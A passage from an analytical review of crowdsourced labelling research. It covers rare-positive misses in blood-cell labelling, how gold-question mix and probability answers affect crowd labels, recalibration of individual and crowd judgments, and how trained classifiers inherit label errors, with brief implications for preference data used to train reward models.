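The first design is better for finding out how people in general respond, and it includes a wider range of them, but it is almost useless for learning how one person differs from another. ThinkAgain needed data on these individual differences, but mostly got data on people in general because volunteers could leave whenever they liked. Psych-101 has both kinds of data because hundreds of researchers had already paid for long sessions with many people. Even with ten million choices, it isn't representative of people rating chatbot replies, since most of its participants come from Western, educated and wealthy populations and most of its experiments are about learning and decisions.

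The two projects also treated the order of answers differently. ThinkAgain's prediction task identified each judgment by the question, the person and the stage. It left out the person's previous answer and the feedback they had received, so the models couldn't learn that someone had recently become more cautious. Psych-101 keeps the whole sequence. This let Centaur use earlier choices, and it let critics remove the instructions, the trials or the choices one at a time to find out what Centaur was using. They couldn't have done this with a table of only items, participants and labels.

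Recording the order and the feedback takes almost no effort in a labelling project. The organiser can then train one model on the items alone, another on the participant's earlier answers alone and a third on both. If the second predicts nearly as well as the third, the third has mostly learned habits and carry-over effects, and it will help little in judging a new item.

Psych-101 also has response times for nearly four million choices. People tended to take longer when Centaur's predictions of their choices were less certain, and this uncertainty explained response times better than the uncertainty of Llama or the cognitive models did. An organiser might use such a model to decide which items people should judge slowly, which is close to the aim of ThinkAgain. But a long response time only shows that someone hesitated, and more time might not have changed their answer.

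## A field experiment that follows judgments into a trained model

ThinkAgain and Psych-101 trained models to predict human behaviour. Most labelling projects instead train a model for tasks such as recognising cells or scoring replies, but the model still learns from people's answers, including any mistakes that many people share. Epping and colleagues followed one shared mistake, the tendency to miss positive cases when they are rare, from individual participants to combined labels and then to neural networks trained on those labels. They ran the experiment on DiagnosUs, the app of the labelling company Centaur Labs, which is unrelated to the Centaur model.

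### When a larger majority misses more

Organisers often deal with individual errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer. To find out when this fails, Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified blood cells in 14 blocks of 80. In the first two blocks, half the cells were blasts. After that, one group saw 10% blasts and the other 90%. The students knew the percentage in each block and got no feedback.

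At 10% prevalence, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. When Epping and colleagues combined random sets of three, five and seven judgments into majority labels, the miss rate rose with the number of judgments combined. At 90% prevalence, false alarms rose in the same way. In nearly all other conditions, including those in an experiment with less extreme prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, combining more judgments reduced errors.

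The arithmetic is simple if everyone has the same probability p of recognising a blast and they answer independently. A majority of three is right if all three people are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p):

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting this from p shows how much worse the majority is than one person:

p − [p³ + 3p²(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

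The result is positive whenever p is below one half, so a majority of people who are usually wrong is wrong even more often.

| Blasts missed by one person | Missed by a majority of three | Missed by a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

Real cells differ in difficulty, so adding votes can stop helping even when the average person is usually right. Suppose three-quarters of blasts are easy and people miss them 10% of the time, while the rest are hard and people miss them 90% of the time. One person misses 30% of blasts on average. The majority vote of a very large group gets all the easy blasts right and all the hard ones wrong, so it misses 25%, and more votes can't lower that figure.

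### Four versions of the same contest

For the field experiment, the app randomly assigned its users to four groups, from which 290 people took part. Two groups answered yes or no to whether a cell was a blast, and two used a slider to give the probability that it was. Within each format, blasts made up 20% of the gold questions for one group and 50% for the other. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every group, and the networks would be trained on the participants' labels for these images.

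The contests used the usual DiagnosUs format. One image in three was a gold question. Contestants received feedback only on the gold questions, and only these counted towards the ranked prizes. Ranked prizes can reward contestants for exaggerating their probabilities.

A participant who judged the required minimum of 200 images saw about 67 gold questions. About 13 of these were blasts in the unbalanced groups and about 33 in the balanced groups. Across gold and unlabelled images, the balanced groups saw 30% blasts, compared with 20% in the unbalanced groups.

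Balancing the gold questions changed three things at once. Participants learned from the feedback that blasts were fairly common, and they saw more confirmed examples of blasts. Their incentives also changed, because someone who always answered "no" would get 80% of the unbalanced gold questions right but only 50% of the balanced ones. The experiment measures the combined effect, which is what an organiser would get by changing the mix, but doesn't show which of the three matters most.

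### Gold questions and answer formats

With balanced gold questions, participants missed fewer of the unlabelled blasts but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became much closer. This held in both formats, for individuals and for crowds of nine. It fits the findings of Wolfe and of Lyu and colleagues about feedback and response criteria. It also shows that feedback on some images changes people's answers to other images mixed in with them.

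Whether fewer misses are worth more false alarms depends on how much harm each error does and how common it is. When one cell in five is a blast, there are four times as many other cells, so one percentage point of false alarms produces as many errors as four points of misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found a poor tradeoff when it inserted extra positive cases into a simulation of breast screening to raise the apparent prevalence. In the second of its two experiments, participants found more targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to 20%, and sensitivity did not improve.

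The answer format had little effect on individuals' error rates but a large effect on crowds' error rates. To make a crowd label, Epping and colleagues drew nine judgments of an image at random, took either the share of "yes" answers or the average probability, and labeled the image "blast" if the result was above 50%. In the groups where 20% of the gold questions were blasts, labels made from probabilities missed far fewer blasts than those made from yes-or-no answers.

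An average can do better than a vote because it keeps information about confidence. Suppose five of nine people give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast and the other four give it 90%. A vote would go five to four against blast, but the average probability is 62%. In an earlier presentation, Epping, Trueblood and colleagues (2023) also reported that probability judgments produced more accurate labels than yes-or-no answers, with fewer judgments.

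### Correcting each person and then the crowd

Stated probabilities can also be systematically wrong, so Epping and colleagues used each participant's gold questions to fit the slope and intercept of a recalibration curve that is linear in log-odds. They applied the curve to all of that person's answers, then averaged the corrected answers in groups of nine. They fitted a second curve to the crowd's averages on the gold questions and used it to correct the averages on the unlabelled images.

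These are the results with 20% blasts among the gold questions:

| Answers used | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Misses by crowds of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% |
| Probabilities as stated | 35–40% | 10–15% | Well below the yes-or-no crowds |
| Each person's probabilities corrected | 58% | About 3% | About 55% |
| Each person's probabilities and the crowd average corrected | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 9% |

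The crowds with both corrections raised false alarms on about 3% of the other cells, slightly more than the other crowds did. It looks odd that the first correction made misses much more common and the second nearly eliminated them.

Epping and colleagues suggest that individual correction can overcorrect when positive cases are rare, and can be unstable because each person answers few gold questions. The second point is plausible, since a curve based on 13 blasts can't be precise. People may also still be learning while they answer those questions, but a single curve treats their first and last answers alike. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), users agreed with the reference answers more often as they judged more clips, and reached their final average of 80–81% after about 75 test clips.

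But the higher miss rate may not be an overcorrection. When only one cell in five is a blast, it takes strong evidence to make a blast more likely than not. Suppose a participant says 60% for a certain kind of cell, and only 35% of those cells are blasts. The curve correctly changes 60% to 35%, which is below the 50% cut-off, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". At the rates in the table, 1,000 cells would produce about 175 errors before individual correction (75 misses and 100 false alarms) and 140 after it (116 misses and 24 false alarms). Correction reduced the total number of errors, but most of those that remained were misses, the more serious kind.

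### Why an average of calibrated answers is too cautious

The crowd has a different problem, which would remain even if every participant were perfectly calibrated. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 cells are blasts, and a participant notices a suspicious feature in 60% of the blasts and 10% of the other cells. They notice it in 1,200 blasts and 800 other cells, so a cell where they notice it has a 60% chance of being a blast. A cell where they don't notice it has a 10% chance. A calibrated participant therefore always answers 60% or 10%.

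Now let three such people judge every cell, with separate chances of noticing the feature:

| People who notice the feature | Blasts | Other cells | Average of the three probabilities | Actual share of blasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 432 | 8 | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | 864 | 216 | 43% | 80% |
| 1 | 576 | 1,944 | 27% | 23% |
| 0 | 128 | 5,832 | 10% | 2% |

When two of the three people notice the feature, the average is 43%. With a 50% cut-off, that counts as "no", although 80% of those cells are blasts. Each person alone misses 40% of the blasts at this cut-off, while the average misses 78%. If the organiser learns from gold questions that 80% of the cells with a 43% average are blasts, misses fall to 35%, with false alarms on 2.8% of the non-blast cells. As in the experiment, misses rise and then fall sharply.

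The average is too cautious because each person's answer already allows for blasts being rare. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes this as counting the prior information twice, which pulls the average too far towards the overall rate. Agreement between people is further evidence, and averaging leaves it out. Forecasting researchers often respond by "extremizing", which means moving the combined probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer (*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, 2015). In the example, that would make the 43% worse by lowering it. A curve fitted to gold questions has an intercept as well as a slope, so it can raise the 43% above 50%.

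The real labels had the same fault. In one set of individually corrected crowd labels, about three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. These labels were the worst calibrated of the four kinds. They were worse than averages of uncorrected answers, probably because the uncorrected answers were too extreme and averaging offset some of that. Correcting each person's answers first would have removed that overconfidence, and averaging would then make the labels too cautious. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews how averaging can spoil the calibration of good forecasts and improve that of overconfident ones.

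The correction an average needs depends on how much people's evidence overlaps. If the three people in the example always noticed the feature in the same cells, their average would already be right. An organiser can't know the overlap in advance, so it makes sense to estimate the correction from the crowd's answers to gold questions.

However, the second correction adds no information about individual cells. A curve with a positive slope keeps the labels in the same order, so a lower cut-off on the uncorrected averages would catch exactly the same blasts. The gold questions show where that cut-off should be and turn the averages into usable probabilities.

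Epping and colleagues applied the crowd correction only to answers they had already corrected person by person. They didn't apply it to the plain averages or to the share of "yes" votes, where it might have amounted to calling a cell a blast if three of nine people said so. The 9% miss rate is therefore strong evidence for correcting the crowd, but it doesn't show that the organiser also needs individual curves, or even probability answers.

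### What the networks inherited

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each kind of crowd label. They started with GoogLeNet, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on four-fifths of the images at a time. They tested it on the remaining fifth, comparing its output with the true answers instead of the crowd's. They repeated this with different splits to produce 100 networks for each kind of label.

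The networks largely reproduced the errors in their labels. They missed more blasts when the labels came from contests with unbalanced gold questions, and fewer when the labels came from probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Among the networks trained on labels from the unbalanced contests, those whose labels had both corrections missed the fewest blasts.

The networks didn't reproduce their labels' errors exactly. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the unbalanced contests missed 24% of blasts, while the labels missed 28%. Most of the other networks from these contests also missed slightly fewer blasts than their labels did, but those trained on the individually corrected averages did not. A network can do better than its labels because it learns features that many cells share. If a crowd misses one blast but recognises several that look like it, the network may classify all of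 them as blasts.

Every kind of network, however, was worse calibrated than the labels it was trained on, although networks trained on fully corrected labels were much better calibrated than the others. The finished model's probabilities therefore need checking even when the labels are good.

A related network shows how large the remaining error can be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used a classifier that the same research group had trained on DiagnosUs probabilities, which had been corrected for each person and then again for the crowd. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were far less confident than that accuracy warranted. Correcting its output with one more log-odds curve reduced its calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005. The corrected probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells.

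Such a correction has a drawback if developers want the model to show which cells people find difficult. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a companion paper, found that corrected probability labels made models more accurate and brought them closer to expert judgments. But it found a trade-off between a model's calibration and its match to human uncertainty. A model that is nearly always right should be confident about many cells that people are unsure about.

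### From the network back to people

New participants could also pick up the classifier's learned caution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged 100 cells with the correct answers shown afterwards, then 100 cells with the classifier's output shown afterwards, and then a test set with no help. In the second stage, one group saw the classifier's original, overcautious probabilities, another saw its corrected probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

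Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two. All three groups became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. The novices whose calibration improved apparently adopted the classifier's general level of confidence without learning which cells warranted more confidence, so the gain came from a uniform shift, as it did in much of the calibration training.

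The shift helped because these novices had started out too extreme. A cautious classifier would presumably worsen the judgments of people who were already underconfident. The experiment also tested participants only within the same session. In a labelling project, annotators who see a model's probabilities as they work may drift towards its level of confidence, and their own probabilities may then need a new recalibration curve.

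### Gold questions that differ from the real stream

Recalibration depends on gold questions that resemble the images the organiser wants labelled. Epping and colleagues ensured this by randomly dividing one collection of images into gold and unlabelled sets. Other organisers often have confirmed answers mainly for clear cases. A recalibration curve fitted to these easy images, where participants' confidence is justified, would leave them overconfident on the hard ones.

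Deliberately balancing the gold questions breaks the condition. Suppose that 50% of the gold questions show blasts, and that 80% of the gold cells with a certain crowd average are blasts, or four blasts for every other cell. In a stream with 20% blasts, there are four other cells for every blast instead of one, so the same average means even odds, or a 50% chance of a blast. An organiser who knows the real prevalence can adjust for this by subtracting ln 4, or about 1.39, from the corrected log-odds. Without that adjustment, the labels will make blasts seem more common than they are.

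Epping and colleagues recommend using two separate sets of gold questions. One comes with feedback and can contain as many positive cases as the organiser needs to keep people alert to them. The other matches the real stream and is used to measure performance. It would make sense to fit the recalibration curves to the second set too, and to give no feedback on it, because that feedback could undo the effect of the first set.

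### How far the results extend

The experiment covers one task with two categories and known answers. To create a stream with 20% blasts, Epping and colleagues showed each normal cell in four orientations and each blast in only one. The 750 unlabelled images therefore came from 300 cells, and a participant could meet the same normal cell more than once. In the unbalanced contests, these repeats included normal gold cells whose answers the participant had already seen, which may have made them easier to recognise. The researchers kept all orientations of a cell on the same side of each training split, so the networks couldn't score well by memorising test cells.

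The published error bars make the results look more certain than they are. For the crowd, they show how much the results vary when a computer redraws nine judgments from the same participants. For the network, they show how much the results vary between splits of the same images. Neither includes the variation from new participants or new cells. The gap between 24% and 28% misses, for example, is six of the 150 blasts.

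Two of the six researchers list Centaur Labs among their affiliations, and Centaur Labs' *Just published* calls DiagnosUs the company's proprietary app. The company benefits if its combination of contests and gold questions is a good way to label rare cases. The randomised experiment is still useful evidence, but an independent replication would be valuable, and no other team appears to have repeated the whole process from gold questions to trained networks. Results from another medical task are also a reason for caution. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report fractures when fractures were rare, but novices became readier to report them. Balanced gold questions might be the wrong remedy for such novices.

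The closest test with text is a much older study, *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010). Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether products matched a search on a shopping site. About 83% of the test items were "not matching". The researchers varied the share of gold questions with that answer from 8% to 84%, and told workers when they got one wrong and why.

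| Share of "not matching" among gold questions | Average accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 85.0% |

Individual workers did best when the gold questions matched the test items, but majority votes did best when the gold questions were balanced. Workers in the matched group may have learned to favour the common answer, which could explain the difference. Favouring the common answer usually makes one person right, but it also leads several people to miss the same uncommon items, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. The evidence is weak because only 25 workers passed the training in the balanced group and 17 in the matched group, but it agrees with the blood cell result, using a different kind of item and 16 years earlier.

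*The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016) tested how document order affects workers' judgments of text when they get no gold questions or feedback. When 10% of the documents were relevant to a topic, workers' "relevant" labels were most often correct if the relevant documents came first and least often correct if they came last. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, order made no significant difference. Each worker in the 10% condition saw only three relevant documents, all on one topic, so the result is mainly a reason to try opening a session with a few known positive cases.

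None of these studies used preference data, where annotators compare two replies rather than look for a rare condition. The mix of gold questions could still teach annotators a habit. If the longer reply is correct in 80% of them, annotators who get feedback may learn to choose longer replies, and a reward model trained on their judgments would then learn the same habit. An organiser can guard against this by balancing the gold questions for length, position and other features that shouldn't decide the answer.

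The crowd correction transfers less well to preferences. If six of nine people call a cell a blast, gold questions can show that such cells are blasts 95% of the time, and the organiser should then raise the label from 67% to 95%. But there may be no correct answer to find when six of nine people prefer reply A. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree because the concept is ambiguous, the spread of their answers is the truth that a model should learn. Changing 67% to 95% would then nearly erase the minority's opinion, and using gold pairs with near-unanimous answers would push the correction curve towards that change.
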